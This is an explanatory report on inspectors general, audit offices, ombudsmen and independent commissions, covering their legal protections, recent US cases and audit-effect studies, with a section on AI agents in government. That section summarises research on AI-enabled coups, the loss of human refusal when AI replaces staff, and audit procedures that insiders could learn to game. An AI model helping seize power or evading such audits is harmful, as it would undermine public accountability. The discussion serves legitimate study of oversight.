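# Inspectors general, auditors and independent agencies as checks on governments that use AI

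## What internal watchdogs are and why AI in government matters to them

Internal watchdogs are public bodies that examine a government from within or close to it. The main types are inspectors general, national audit offices, ethics offices, ombudsmen and independent commissions. Their staff can enter a department, read its files and question the people who wrote them, though in most cases they cannot order anyone to stop. Courts, by contrast, have to wait until somebody sues, and legislatures learn much of what they know about a department from the department itself.

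Governments have begun to let AI systems prepare official decisions, and sometimes make them. This changes what internal watchdogs can find in the files and how many people they can question.

### The institutions and their powers

An inspector general (IG) audits and investigates a government agency from within, and reports to both the agency's head and the legislature. The IG's auditors, investigators and lawyers make up the office of inspector general (OIG). The US federal government had 70 IGs established by statute in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). The president appoints the IGs of large departments with the Senate's consent, and the heads of most smaller bodies appoint their own. An agency head cannot forbid an IG's audit, except in some national security cases. IGs can read agency records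 directly, subpoena documents, put witnesses under oath, hire their own staff, and take complaints from employees, whose identities they must protect. A. Sprightley Ryan, a former IG of the Smithsonian Institution, described the role as "an internal cop and an internal auditor", as quoted in the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service's *President Trump’s firing of inspectors general threatens government accountability and efficiency*.

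A recent case shows what an inspector general (IG) can and cannot do. In March 2025 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, used a personal phone to post the strike times of American aircraft over Yemen to a group chat that included a journalist. The chat was on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The two senior members of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for a review, and in December the Department of Defense (DoD) Inspector General (2025) concluded that the secretary had broken department rules on personal devices and unapproved apps. The IG also found that the secretary and his office had failed to keep the messages as official records, as federal law requires. The report's only recommendation was to a security office at US Central Command and concerned the marking of classified paragraphs, while a companion report recommended better training for senior officials. The IG had no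 power to discipline the secretary. The senators had also asked how the White House's messaging policies differed from the department's, but the IG did not answer because it lacked jurisdiction.

A supreme audit institution is a country's highest public audit body, and it works from outside the departments. The American one is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which is led by the Comptroller General and audits the executive for Congress. The Netherlands Court of Audit is a European counterpart. The GAO has broad authority to investigate and report (Congressional Research Service, 2021), and it can follow a problem across several agencies, while most IGs must stay within one. It also writes the standards that IGs follow in their audits. In May 2026, at the request of members of a House committee, it published a study of how IGs police one another. The GAO recommended changes to the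 procedures of the committee that handles complaints of misconduct against IGs. That committee is part of the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which coordinates the IGs.

Ethics offices have a narrower job. The US Office of Government Ethics reviews the financial disclosures of the president's nominees for senior posts and advises agencies on conflicts of interest. The president appoints its director with the Senate's approval. The office can tell an agency that an official's shareholding is a problem and press for its sale, but it leaves punishment to the agency or, if there may have been a crime, to the Justice Department.

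An ombudsman starts with a complaint from a member of the public. Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman investigates complaints against government departments and reports to Parliament. Its final report on how the Department for Work and Pensions had told women born in the 1950s that their state pension age was rising, published in March 2024, found maladministration and recommended a remedy. In January 2026 the responsible minister, McFadden, told Parliament in *Government response to Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman’s (PHSO) Investigation* that letters could have gone out earlier. He apologised but refused to pay compensation, arguing that most of the women already knew about the change and that a flat-rate scheme costing up to £10.3 billion would mostly pay people who had suffered no injustice. When the government rejects a remedy, an ombudsman can do little more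 than turn to Parliament, and the ombudsman, Paula Sussex, wrote to a parliamentary committee to express disappointment, as summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Paula Sussex, Ombudsman and Chair, Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (2026).

Most of these bodies can investigate, obtain records, publish what they find and refer cases to someone else. They deliberately lack the power to give orders, because an auditor who helps to run a programme will sooner or later have to audit his own work. According to the Congressional Research Service, when a House committee recommended a single head for audit and investigation at the federal health department in 1976, it wanted an official with "no program operating responsibilities".

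An independent commission is a multi-member public body whose members the legislature meant to protect from dismissal over policy. Congress created the first modern American one, the Interstate Commerce Commission, in 1887 to regulate the railroads. Many commissions write rules, investigate breaches and take enforcement action, subject to court review. Their main work is regulating companies, but they also check the executive, less obviously, by holding a share of government power that the president cannot direct by threatening to fire people. In the United States that protection has largely gone. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how the Supreme Court, on June 29, 2026, overruled the precedent that had let Congress provide it for ninety years.

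### The oversight chain

A watchdog that cannot give orders has an effect only if five conditions are met in order: independence, access, detection, publication and consequence. An invented case illustrates each one.

Suppose a regional housing office needs a firm to inspect flood-damaged homes. The work is worth $900,000, and the law requires open bidding on anything above $250,000. The regional director wants her brother's firm to have it. She tells a contracts clerk to split the job into four contracts of $225,000, and all four go to his firm. The clerk does as he is told, but two weeks later he calls the inspector general's hotline.

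An IG needs independence first. The head of the housing department is an old ally of the director and would like the matter to go away. By law he cannot forbid the audit, but if he or the president can remove the IG or withhold money the office needs, the IG has a reason to avoid it. Statutory protections are meant to reduce that pressure. President Trump showed how much an IG's independence depends on them when he removed 18 IGs early in his second term without giving Congress the notice the law requires.

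Next the investigators need access to evidence. They ask for the contract files, the director's emails and the payment records, and they subpoena documents that show who owns the firm. They question the clerk under oath. If the emails no longer exist, or the department takes a year to hand them over, the case may end here even though nobody formally refused a request.

The wrongdoing is hard to detect because each of the four contracts looks regular on its own. An auditor has to compare them and question why all four involve the same firm and the same week. The investigators knew where to look because of the clerk's phone call. An understaffed office that samples one contract in fifty would probably have missed it.

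The OIG then publishes its audit report. The law requires most federal IGs to post it on their websites within three days of the agency head receiving the final version. Without that rule, the department could ignore the report and keep it from the public.

Consequence is the link that the IG controls least. The department head may cancel the contracts and dismiss the director, prosecutors may bring charges, and a congressional committee may hold a hearing. But any of them may do nothing. The IG can then report to Congress, in a twice-yearly report, that the agency has not completed corrective action on the recommendation.

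Doing one step well does not make up for failing at another. The British pensions investigation succeeded through publication and even won an apology, but it failed at the last step, over money. In the Signal case, the trouble began with access, because some of the evidence was already gone.

### AI models, AI agents and AI-run agencies

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Developers run enormous numbers of examples through it and adjust its numerical settings, often billions of them, until its outputs are good enough. Given an application for housing aid, a model might produce a summary, a score or a draft refusal. An auditor can read the rules in ordinary software and see what they require, but can learn very little from reading a model's settings.

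An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. A model on its own might draft the refusal letter, while an agent might open the applicant's file, query a tax database, write the letter, send it and close the case.

An AI-run agency is a public body in which AI systems make or prepare a large share of decisions and few staff handle individual cases. The closest real plan is in the United Arab Emirates, whose cabinet announced in April 2026 that AI agents would deliver half of government services within two years. *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (The National, 2026) quotes the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, as saying that AI now "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". The cabinet has since approved a first list of services, including those for citizens, residents and businesses,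 and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. The government evidently plans to keep these employees, but it is unclear how many will still look at individual cases.

American agencies are less explicit about this. They reported 3,611 uses of AI in the government's 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact. Caputo points out that they are adopting the technology while the government cuts its expert workforce. The inventory counts uses, not decisions, so it doesn't show how close any office is to running on AI.

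### Fewer witnesses, fuller records

Watchdogs have always relied on two kinds of evidence, paper trails and staff who can testify. Staff can also refuse or report an improper order before any investigation starts. The clerk in the housing case could have done either. If an AI agent had been in his place, the director would have typed an instruction, the agent would have produced four contracts within seconds, and nobody would have reported it to the hotline.

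The research group Forethought treats this as a general danger. Its *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that accountability rests partly on officials and soldiers who refuse or "slow-roll" plainly unlawful orders, and that automation could leave nobody to do so. It cites South Korea in 2024, where several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a similar case about police forces and armies: they can decline to carry out an order, and a government that automates them has less need to worry that they will. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) takes the idea furthest, noting that even dictators depend on other people and considering what happens when they no longer do. That scenario assumes AI far more capable than anything available when Forethought published it, but software that can process a contract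 is enough to replace the clerk.

How much is lost depends on how often officials actually resist, and they may not do so often. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) cites the sociologist Max Weber's ideal civil servant, who carries out an order exactly as if it matched his own convictions. Civil service careers also reward predictability, and the invented clerk split the contract before calling. But even if officials rarely resist, the paper also notes that bureaucracy presupposes officials who are moral agents, who bear responsibility for what they do and respond to the threat of a penalty. An investigator can offer a frightened clerk protection or warn him about perjury, but neither has an obvious equivalent for software.

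Developers could perhaps build the refusal into AI systems. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, describes the need for many people's cooperation as a natural check on illegitimate power. Anthropic wants the model to count itself among those "many hands" and refuse to help, even when the request comes from Anthropic. The absolute prohibitions cover only severe and flagrant attempts to seize power, and they restrict the model's own actions without giving it a duty to stop others. Most other cases fall to the model's judgement, including a split housing contract, if the model noticed it. There is even less work on AI systems that would report wrongdoing. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) identifies perhaps one earlier article that directly addresses the problem. It also relays a concern that a fully digital workplace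 can take away the remaining employees' ability to disobey. For example, a clerk can't delay a form that the system forwards automatically, as he could by leaving a paper one at the bottom of a tray.

Human officials often leave little evidence of what they did, and some deliberately avoid leaving it. When the DoD Inspector General asked for the defense secretary's Signal messages, the department could supply only some of them, because the chat's settings had deleted the rest. The secretary declined an interview and sent a written statement. To fill the gap, the investigators had to rely in part on the transcript that *The Atlantic* had published, and they interviewed four current and former officials to establish who had been in the room during the strikes. News From The States reported that eight officials also told them about other Signal groups the secretary had created.

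An AI agent could leave a far better record. It takes in text and produces text, and a log can capture all of it: the instruction, each file the agent opened, each step it took and the result. The Forethought article that warns about the loss of human refusal also argues that AI systems should be far easier to audit than people, because a model writes out its reasoning as it works and other AI systems can scan that reasoning for anything suspicious. In the housing office, such a log would hold the director's instruction word for word. A search for split contracts could cover every purchase the department made that year, so detection would no longer depend on a clerk's conscience. Caputo similarly expects AI to let courts, legislators and the public query very large records at much lower cost than before.

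For a log of an AI agent's steps to help an overseer, it would have to exist and somebody would have to be able to understand it. Forethought notes that government contracts with AI companies often require zero data retention, meaning that the company keeps no copy of what went in or came out. Even when records exist, they can be hard to understand. Caputo gives an example from before AI, a recent revision of the US limit on fine-particle air pollution that took three years to change one number, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page explanation. All of that was on the record, but hardly anyone could follow it. Caputo also says that an overseer needs to know both the reasons for a decision and who was responsible for it. A log could explain the reasons well and still leave unclear who was responsible, especially if the agent was following a general instruction that an official issued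 months earlier.

The logging rules, registers and review procedures that governments are building to make their AI systems auditable also carry a risk. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) warns that they make the line between what passes review and what fails more stable, and therefore easier to learn. Insiders who arrive with a new government could probe that line until they know how to stay on the right side of it, which would be harder with a suspicious clerk, who is less consistent than a written procedure.

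In the invented housing case, once an AI agent replaces the clerk, what the IG can find depends on whether the office kept its logs, and the director decides that. If the logs exist, the IG can read the director's order in her own words, which is more than the clerk could have proved. If they don't, the IG has only four contracts, all of them in order, and no one to question.

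## The legal protections that make a watchdog independent

An inspector general works in the same department as the people she investigates, and someone senior to them can usually dismiss her. Since 1976, Congress has passed a series of rules to make this arrangement work. Most of these rules delay or expose pressure on inspectors general, and very few forbid it.

### How Congress built the office

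Congress gave the State Department an "inspector general and comptroller" in 1959, and the Kennedy administration set up an inspector general (IG) at the Department of Agriculture in 1962. The modern office began at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. According to the Congressional Research Service, congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement there and weaknesses in the department's own audit and investigation units. Congress responded in 1976 by creating an IG for the department, much as a House committee had recommended. It created another at the new Department of Energy a year later.

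The Inspector General Act of 1978 created 12 more inspector general (IG) offices. *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General* (Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman, 2026) counts it among the reforms that followed Watergate, the scandal that forced President Nixon to resign. The Senate committee behind the bill wanted to end an "inherent conflict of interest", in which managers controlled the people who audited their programmes. Congress therefore required IGs to keep both Congress and the agency head "fully and currently informed" of serious problems, so an agency head can no longer hide a damaging audit by being its only reader. The committee expected some friction between IGs and agency heads and thought it worth having.

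In 1988, ten years after the Act passed, Congress extended it to the Justice and Treasury departments and to smaller bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission, whose heads could appoint their own IGs. Congress also gave the IG of each large department a separate appropriation, which makes it hard for the department to spend the IG's money on something else. It required other federal auditors to review each IG office's work.

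The 2008 amendments were meant to make IGs less dependent on the executive. Presidents had set up the IGs' two coordinating councils by executive order, and a later president could have abolished them the same way. Congress replaced them with a statutory body, CIGIE. Congress also gave IGs access to independent lawyers, because an IG can hardly rely on a department's own lawyers to judge whether the department broke the law, and required that Congress be notified before an IG is removed.

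In 2016, Congress strengthened IGs' general access to agency records and exempted them from a privacy law's restrictions on comparing computer records held by different agencies. An investigator might use such a comparison to find people who draw a disability benefit from one agency while working for another.

Congress last changed the law in 2022, in response to removals of IGs under President Obama and in President Trump's first term. In 2020, Trump had removed or replaced two permanent and two acting IGs within two months. The law then required a president to give only "the reasons" for a removal, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act*, and a single sentence could be enough. Congress now requires detailed reasons. It also limited when a president can put an IG on leave and whom he can choose as a stand-in.

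### Appointment and removal

Of the 70 statutory inspectors general, 35 need Senate confirmation and 35 are appointed by the head of the agency they audit. According to the Congressional Research Service, the two groups also differ in ways besides how they are appointed.

| | Senate-confirmed IGs (35) | Agency-appointed IGs (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Where they work | 33 in departments and larger agencies, plus the CIA and the intelligence community | 30 in smaller federal bodies, 5 in agencies of the legislative branch |
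| Who can remove them | The president, for any reason | Usually the agency head, for any reason; two-thirds of the members where a board or commission is in charge |
| Notice to Congress | 30 days ahead; for the two intelligence posts, only to the intelligence committees | 30 days ahead in the smaller federal bodies; no explicit advance notice in the legislative branch |
| Money | A separate appropriation | Part of the agency's appropriation |

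Whoever appoints an IG must do so "without regard to political affiliation" and choose a person of integrity with demonstrated ability in a field such as auditing, law or investigation. CIGIE must recommend candidates for vacancies, but the president or the agency head makes the choice, and the person they choose may be both qualified and loyal to them.

It isn't clear whether the president or the agency head should appoint an inspector general (IG). Gary Kepplinger, then general counsel of the Government Accountability Office, argued in 2009 that an IG's independence grows with the distance between the appointing official and the audited agency, which favours appointment by the president. Others reply that presidential appointment makes the job political. It is also slow, since each nominee needs vetting and a Senate vote, and an acting IG may run the office for a long time meanwhile.

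The president may remove a Senate-confirmed IG for any reason, but in most cases he must give both houses of Congress his reasons 30 days beforehand. The notice must contain a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2025), and cover any open or completed inquiry into the IG. Congress can use the month to ask questions or hold a hearing, but the notice rule gives it no veto. President Biden followed these rules when he removed the IG of the Railroad Retirement Board in 2024, but President Trump removed IGs in early 2025 without giving the notice.

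For decades, custom protected inspectors general better than the statute did. President Reagan removed all of them when he took office in 1981, but later practice disfavoured removing them when a new president took office, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Only the inspectors general of the Postal Service and the Capitol Police have fixed terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and “For Cause” Removal Provisions* (2026) notes that a fixed term alone might discourage a president from removing someone but does not prevent it.

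Some agency-appointed IGs are harder to dismiss than the Pentagon's. Where five commissioners run an agency, four must agree in writing to remove the IG. The Capitol Police Board must agree unanimously. The Postal Service has the strictest rule, which allows removal only for cause, such as malfeasance or neglect of duty, and requires written consent from at least seven of its nine governors and three members of the Postal Regulatory Commission, a separate body.

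Requiring a two-thirds vote to remove an IG protects the IG only to the extent that the people voting are independent. Since the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling, the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. The president still cannot dismiss that commission's IG himself, but he can dismiss commissioners who refuse to do it and nominate replacements.

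### Acting officials and budgets

When the IG of a large department leaves, a deputy she has designated in writing takes over automatically. The president can choose someone else, but that person must have served in an IG's office for at least 90 of the previous 365 days, and the president must give Congress 30 days' notice. These conditions keep out a political aide with no auditing background, but the president can still pick the most accommodating of the eligible people. He can also leave the post without a nominee as long as he reports to Congress on an extended vacancy.

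People disagree about whether acting IGs are weaker than permanent ones. An acting IG who hopes for the permanent job has a reason not to annoy the people who will fill it. CIGIE's leaders told the Senate in 2016 that a permanent IG has more authority to set new policies and "inevitably will be seen as having greater independence". Some IGs and OIG employees whom GAO later surveyed disagreed, saying that acting IGs have the same legal powers and are typically career staff who care about independence. Both can be true, since an acting IG could have the same powers but less incentive to use them.

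The budget rules work by disclosure. An IG in the executive branch sends her budget estimate to the agency head, who sends the president a request along with any comments from her. The president's budget must then show Congress both the IG's original estimate and the amount he proposes. If she comments that his amount would "substantially inhibit" her work, Congress receives those comments too. Legislators can therefore see a cut and who made it, but they don't have to reverse it. In 2018, the minority staff of a Senate committee questioned whether the president was consistently following these rules.

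After Congress approves funding, an agency-appointed IG's money is more exposed to reallocation than a presidentially appointed IG's, because it is held in the agency's own account. Appropriations committees can earmark a sum for the IG and require notice before anyone moves it, but the Congressional Research Service still considers such funds more vulnerable.

### Records, subpoenas and reports

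An IG has direct access to her own agency's records but can only request assistance in getting evidence held by other government bodies. The IGs of the CIA and the intelligence community must certify in their regular reports whether they had "full and direct access" to the information they needed, so a refusal is at least on record. None of this helps if the records no longer exist, as with the defense secretary's deleted Signal messages.

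An IG can subpoena documents held outside government, for example by a contractor. The Congressional Research Service's list of IG powers does not include a general power to make witnesses attend interviews. Since 2002, agents in some OIGs have also had police powers, which let them carry firearms, make arrests without a warrant and apply for search warrants. These powers are more useful for investigating a fraudulent supplier than for questioning a cabinet secretary who does not want to be interviewed.

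Most IGs send their twice-yearly report to the agency head first, by the end of April and the end of October. The head has 30 days to forward it to Congress and may add comments but not change the text. The public gets it within 60 days. If an IG finds a problem in early October and relies on the spring report, Congress may not hear of it until the end of May. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, criticizes the figures the law requires in these reports, such as the value of disallowed costs, for measuring an office's output rather than whether anything improved.

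An IG who finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem must report it to the agency head immediately, and the head must send the report to Congress, unaltered, within seven days. This report, known as the seven-day letter, is the fastest formal warning an IG can give. But it requires her to decide that her own agency's conduct is flagrant and to tell the agency head so, which is a lot to ask when the head may be able to dismiss her.

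The three-day publication rule covers audits, inspections and evaluations by the 63 offices under the Inspector General Act, but the law doesn't list investigations of individual misconduct. The other seven statutory inspectors general have no explicit duty to post such reports, and the Capitol Police inspector general's website lists only other auditors' reviews of the office's work.

### CIGIE's role

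CIGIE's members include all the statutory IGs and representatives of bodies such as the FBI. They elect one of the IGs as chair. The council trains auditors and investigators, organises the reviews in which one OIG checks another's work, writes the standards for inspections and investigations, and runs oversight.gov, a searchable collection of IG reports. Since 2016 it has also settled disputes between IGs over jurisdiction.

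The Integrity Committee, which handles complaints against inspectors general (IGs), consists of four IGs, the FBI's representative and the director of the Office of Government Ethics. This keeps agency heads from investigating their own IGs, but it means that IGs judge one another.

CIGIE is funded mainly by contributions from its members' budgets, with some money from Congress for oversight.gov. In September 2025, officials at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, declined to release CIGIE's funds, and it effectively shut down for more than a month. Oversight.gov went offline, along with a number of OIG websites that CIGIE hosts, including pages for reporting fraud, although the three-day publication rule remained in force.

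### GAO's stronger position

Congress put GAO in the legislative branch when it created the office in 1921, as the R Street Institute's *It's Time to Reform the Appointment Process* notes. The Comptroller General serves a 15-year term, longer than any president can stay in office, and cannot be reappointed.

A commission of ten congressional leaders and committee members, drawn from both parties and both chambers, recommends at least three candidates for Comptroller General. According to GAO's *U.S. Comptroller General*, the president may ask for more names before nominating one of the people recommended, and the Senate then votes. Once in office, the Comptroller General answers only to Congress. The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 31 Money and Finance*, allows removal by impeachment or by a joint resolution of Congress. The resolution requires notice, an opportunity for a hearing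 and a listed ground such as permanent disability or inefficiency.

The procedure for appointing the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) has always depended on goodwill. *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) describes earlier appointments. In 1981 the commission agreed on eight names, and President Reagan nominated one of them. After the next term ended in 1996, the members could not agree, so each party sent President Clinton its own list. Clinton had a third list and nominated David Walker, who was on all three. The Senate confirmed Walker more than two years after the post fell vacant. The parties split again before President Obama nominated Gene Dodaro in 2010, after about 20 interviews.

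When Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, Orice Williams Brown, whom he had designated under the statute, became acting Comptroller General. The University of Maryland points out that an acting Comptroller General lacks the tenure protection of a confirmed one. In November 2026, Republican leaders skipped the commission's deliberations. Committee staff asked some Democratic offices on a Wednesday afternoon to submit names by 8 a.m. the next day. Rand Paul, the committee chairman, replied that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and could submit a list, as both parties had done under Obama.

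President Trump then nominated Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, to head GAO. Ueland would move from the office that manages the budget to the one that judges whether it does so legally. GAO has repeatedly accused the administration of illegally withholding money that Congress had approved. In September it found the cancellation of $810 million unlawful (Krawzak, 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*). A committee approved the nomination, but the Republican senator Thom Tillis blocked it from a group vote (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation*). By December 5 Republican leaders had left Ueland out of the package of nominees they hoped to confirm before the session ended (Anderson, 2026, *GAO Watchdog*).

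GAO's place outside the executive branch makes the Comptroller General hard to fire, but it also gives the president an argument for ignoring what GAO finds. The administration dismisses GAO's legal opinions, arguing that a legislative body has no authority over the executive branch.

### The international standard

The International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), whose members are national audit offices, adopted its founding principles in Lima in 1977. INTOSAI's *Lima Declaration Mexico Declaration* contains them and a later declaration. The Lima principles call for countries to put the audit office's independence and the rules for removing its members in the constitution. Under the principles, the office should also be able to request money directly from whoever decides the national budget. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), by contrast, is based on ordinary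 statutes, which Congress can amend. The 1977 principles also called for audits of government computer systems, including how officials prevented their misuse.

The Lima Declaration says that auditors inside a department are "necessarily" subordinate to its head, but should be as independent as the constitution allows. US inspectors general are much more independent than the internal auditors it describes, because they have their own channel to Congress and, at the large departments, a boss the secretary cannot overrule. But the declaration treats only external bodies as capable of full audit independence, and says that even they cannot be absolutely independent of the state, because they are part of it.

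It also distinguishes audits done before money is paid out from those done afterwards. An early audit can prevent damage, but it blurs who is responsible. American IGs now face this problem because the Biden and second Trump administrations have both involved them in designing anti-fraud programmes since the pandemic. The Congressional Research Service warns that they may later have to audit procedures they helped to write.

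Thirty years after Lima, INTOSAI's members set out eight principles in Mexico City, which INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2007) lists. In plainer words, a national audit institution needs:

1. a legal framework that spells out its independence and works in practice;
2. independent leaders, with secure tenure and legal immunity for their normal work;
3. a broad mandate and full discretion in carrying it out;
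4. unrestricted access to information;
5. the right and the duty to report on its work;
6. freedom to decide what its reports contain, when they appear and how to publish them;
7. effective ways to follow up its recommendations;
8. control over its own finances and management, with enough staff and money.

The UN General Assembly has recognised the Lima principles in two resolutions, according to IDI's *INTOSAI publications related to SAI Independence*. Still, auditors wrote both the Lima and Mexico declarations, and governments are free to ignore them. INTOSAI acknowledged in the Mexico declaration that no audit institution met all of the detailed provisions. GAO meets the provision for a long fixed term but does not fully meet the one for an appointment process independent of the executive. A US inspector general has neither a secure term nor a budget free of executive control.

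### When the watched choose the watcher

In 1978 Congress wanted to stop managers from controlling their own auditors. At the large departments, it moved that control from the secretary to the president. This works well enough when a regional director steers contracts to her brother, because the president has no stake in the matter, but it works badly when the department was doing what the president wanted. At the smaller agencies the conflict of interest is more direct, because the official who appoints the inspector general often also runs the programmes under audit and controls the inspector general's budget.

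The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is an example of how these powers can be concentrated in one office. In 2025 it withheld the funds of the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE). By law, OMB's deputy director for management is also CIGIE's executive chairperson. Eric Ueland held both positions when the president nominated him to run the Government Accountability Office.

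Limiting removal to stated causes would be the direct remedy, but a president or agency head might then be unable to remove an IG who was simply bad at the job. It is also unclear, after the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling, how far Congress may restrict such removals. GAO suggested in 1989 that independence is largely "a state of mind of the auditor", which no statute can supply. Eichenthal and colleagues, one of whom is New York State's inspector general, argue that IGs have also depended on support from both parties in Congress, which they think has collapsed.

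## How much audits and inspections change official conduct

A watchdog's independence is worth protecting only if independent watchdogs change what officials do. American inspectors general (IGs) publish many figures about their work, but most measure their offices' output. Better evidence on behaviour comes from Indonesian villages and Brazilian towns, where researchers compared places that faced an audit with places that did not.

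### The official American figures

CIGIE, the IGs' coordinating council, totals its members' results each year. Its *Annual Report to the President and Congress* (2025) covers fiscal 2024, the last full fiscal year before the removals. The next edition, published in February 2026, covers fiscal 2025.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit, inspection and evaluation reports | 2,042 | 1,999 |
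| Successful prosecutions | 3,675 | 3,957 |
| Successful civil actions | 1,015 | 1,332 |
| Dismissals, reprimands and other personnel actions | 3,037 | 3,091 |
| Savings identified in audits | $52.7 billion | $45.0 billion |
| Money from investigations | $18.4 billion | $20.6 billion |

Prosecutions rose in 2025 even though some other kinds of output fell. A fraud case can take years to reach a verdict, so the 2025 count partly reflects work that IGs did years earlier. The longer trend is mostly down. Successful civil actions fell from 1,861 in fiscal 2015 to 1,015 in fiscal 2024, and prosecutions fell from 5,553 to 3,675. The totals can't show whether there was less fraud, whether IGs caught less of it, or whether prosecutors took fewer of their cases.

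CIGIE adds the two dollar amounts, which gives about $71.1 billion for 2024 and $65.6 billion for 2025. It divides each total by the offices' combined budget of about $3.9 billion and reports a return per dollar of $18 for 2024 and $17 for 2025. The 2024 edition called the total "monetary accomplishments", but the next edition changed this to "potential savings", which is more accurate.

### What counts as a saving

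The audit figure has two parts. A questioned cost is spending that an auditor thinks broke a rule, lacked paperwork or was unnecessary. "Funds put to better use" is money that an agency could use more efficiently if it followed a recommendation. An IG can report either amount before the agency has acted.

CIGIE's *Toolkit for Identifying and Reporting Monetary Impact* (2024) gives an example. An IG questions $50,000 of spending, of which $35,000 seems to violate agency policy and $15,000 lacks documentation. The agency then finds all the documents and concludes that $5,000 of the $35,000 was within policy. It disallows the remaining $30,000, meaning it agrees that the government should not have borne the cost. The agency still has to get that money back, but the IG's potential savings remain $50,000. IGs used to have to report disallowed costs too, but under a 2022 law only agency heads must.

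Many of the amounts are also estimates. IGs commonly project from a sample of payments to a whole programme, and some forecast savings over future years, usually three or fewer. An IG can also count staff time by multiplying the hours a reform would save by an hourly wage. These methods are reasonable, but they make the total vary widely from year to year. Funds put to better use came to $14.6 billion in fiscal 2019, $74.6 billion in 2023 and $26.4 billion in 2024. A single report can also account for much of a year's total. DHS OIG's *From the Desk of Inspector General* (2025) describes an audit of federal pandemic grants that questioned more than $8.1 billion, over a third of the questioned costs that all IGs reported for fiscal 2025.

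The money from investigations is more certain, but the government hasn't collected all of it either. It consists mainly of sums that courts ordered or defendants agreed to pay, plus voluntary repayments. One Nevada man obtained over $11 million in pandemic loans by fraud and spent millions of it on gambling, luxury vehicles and property. A court ordered him to repay over $11 million, and an order like that counts in full whether or not the government ever collects the money. If only the money from investigations were counted, the return for 2025 would be about $5 for each dollar spent.

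An official at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) told FedScoop that about 77% of its recommendations on duplication and cost savings since 2011 had led to action. GAO puts the financial benefits of that work at about $774.3 billion, which it calls a rough estimate. But an agency that follows a recommendation might have made the same change without it.

### Indonesia's village roads

Testing whether audits change behaviour requires comparing similar officials who did and did not expect one. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, made this comparison in 608 Indonesian villages. Each was about to surface a dirt road, usually with sand, rocks and gravel, under a national programme that typically gave a village about $8,800. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of these projects. Olken randomly chose some subdistricts where villages were told that an audit was certain,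 after the money was awarded but before work began.

Measuring theft was difficult. Once the roads were finished, engineers dug ten holes in each one to estimate how much material it contained. They asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Some sand always blows off the truck, so Olken also built four short test roads to learn how much material is lost without theft. He counted the difference between what a village said it had spent and what the engineers estimated the road had cost as missing money.

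In villages with the usual small chance of an audit, 27.7% of road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% where an audit was certain, a reduction of about 30%. The estimate for roads alone is somewhat uncertain, since one statistical method puts the reduction at only 4.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Including the culverts and retaining walls built alongside the roads gives a more consistent estimate of about nine points.

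Villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than those still waiting for their only audit. The threat of an audit seems to have made the difference, rather than anything the auditors corrected.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing, though, even when officials knew the auditors were coming. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts or unwritten tenders, and rarely enough to convict anyone. Project officials facing an audit also gave more jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not check. Olken suggests that they may have swapped one form of corruption for another, although relatives might also have been more reliable workers.

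### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing how randomly chosen municipalities had spent federal money, publishing the reports and sending them to the media. It audited some towns before the 2004 local elections and others afterwards, so only some voters knew the findings when they voted. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2007) compared the two groups and found that the audits reduced a sitting mayor's chance of re-election by about 20%. The effect was larger in towns with a local radio station. The study covered 373 municipalities, according to J-PAL's *Politicians, Publicly-Released Audits of Corruption, and Electoral Outcomes in Brazil*.

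*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan 2016) tested whether audits reduce later corruption, which election losses alone cannot show. Because the lottery continued, it selected some towns more than once. Corruption in those towns was 8% lower than it would have been without the earlier audit, and the chance of later legal action was 20% higher.

This 8% and Olken's 30% measure different things. The Indonesian officials knew that a particular road would be audited. The Brazilian mayors had already been audited and, like the mayors they were compared with, faced only a chance of an audit in the future. An audit that officials know is coming probably deters them more than a past one, but the two countries differ in too many other ways to be sure.

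### Courts and voters

The two main ways an audit can discourage misconduct are by raising the risk of legal punishment and by letting voters learn what an official did. Avis and colleagues used a mathematical model of mayors' choices to separate these effects. They attribute most of the fall in corruption to fear of consequences other than losing an election. This conclusion depends on the model's assumptions, so it is less certain than the estimated 8% fall.

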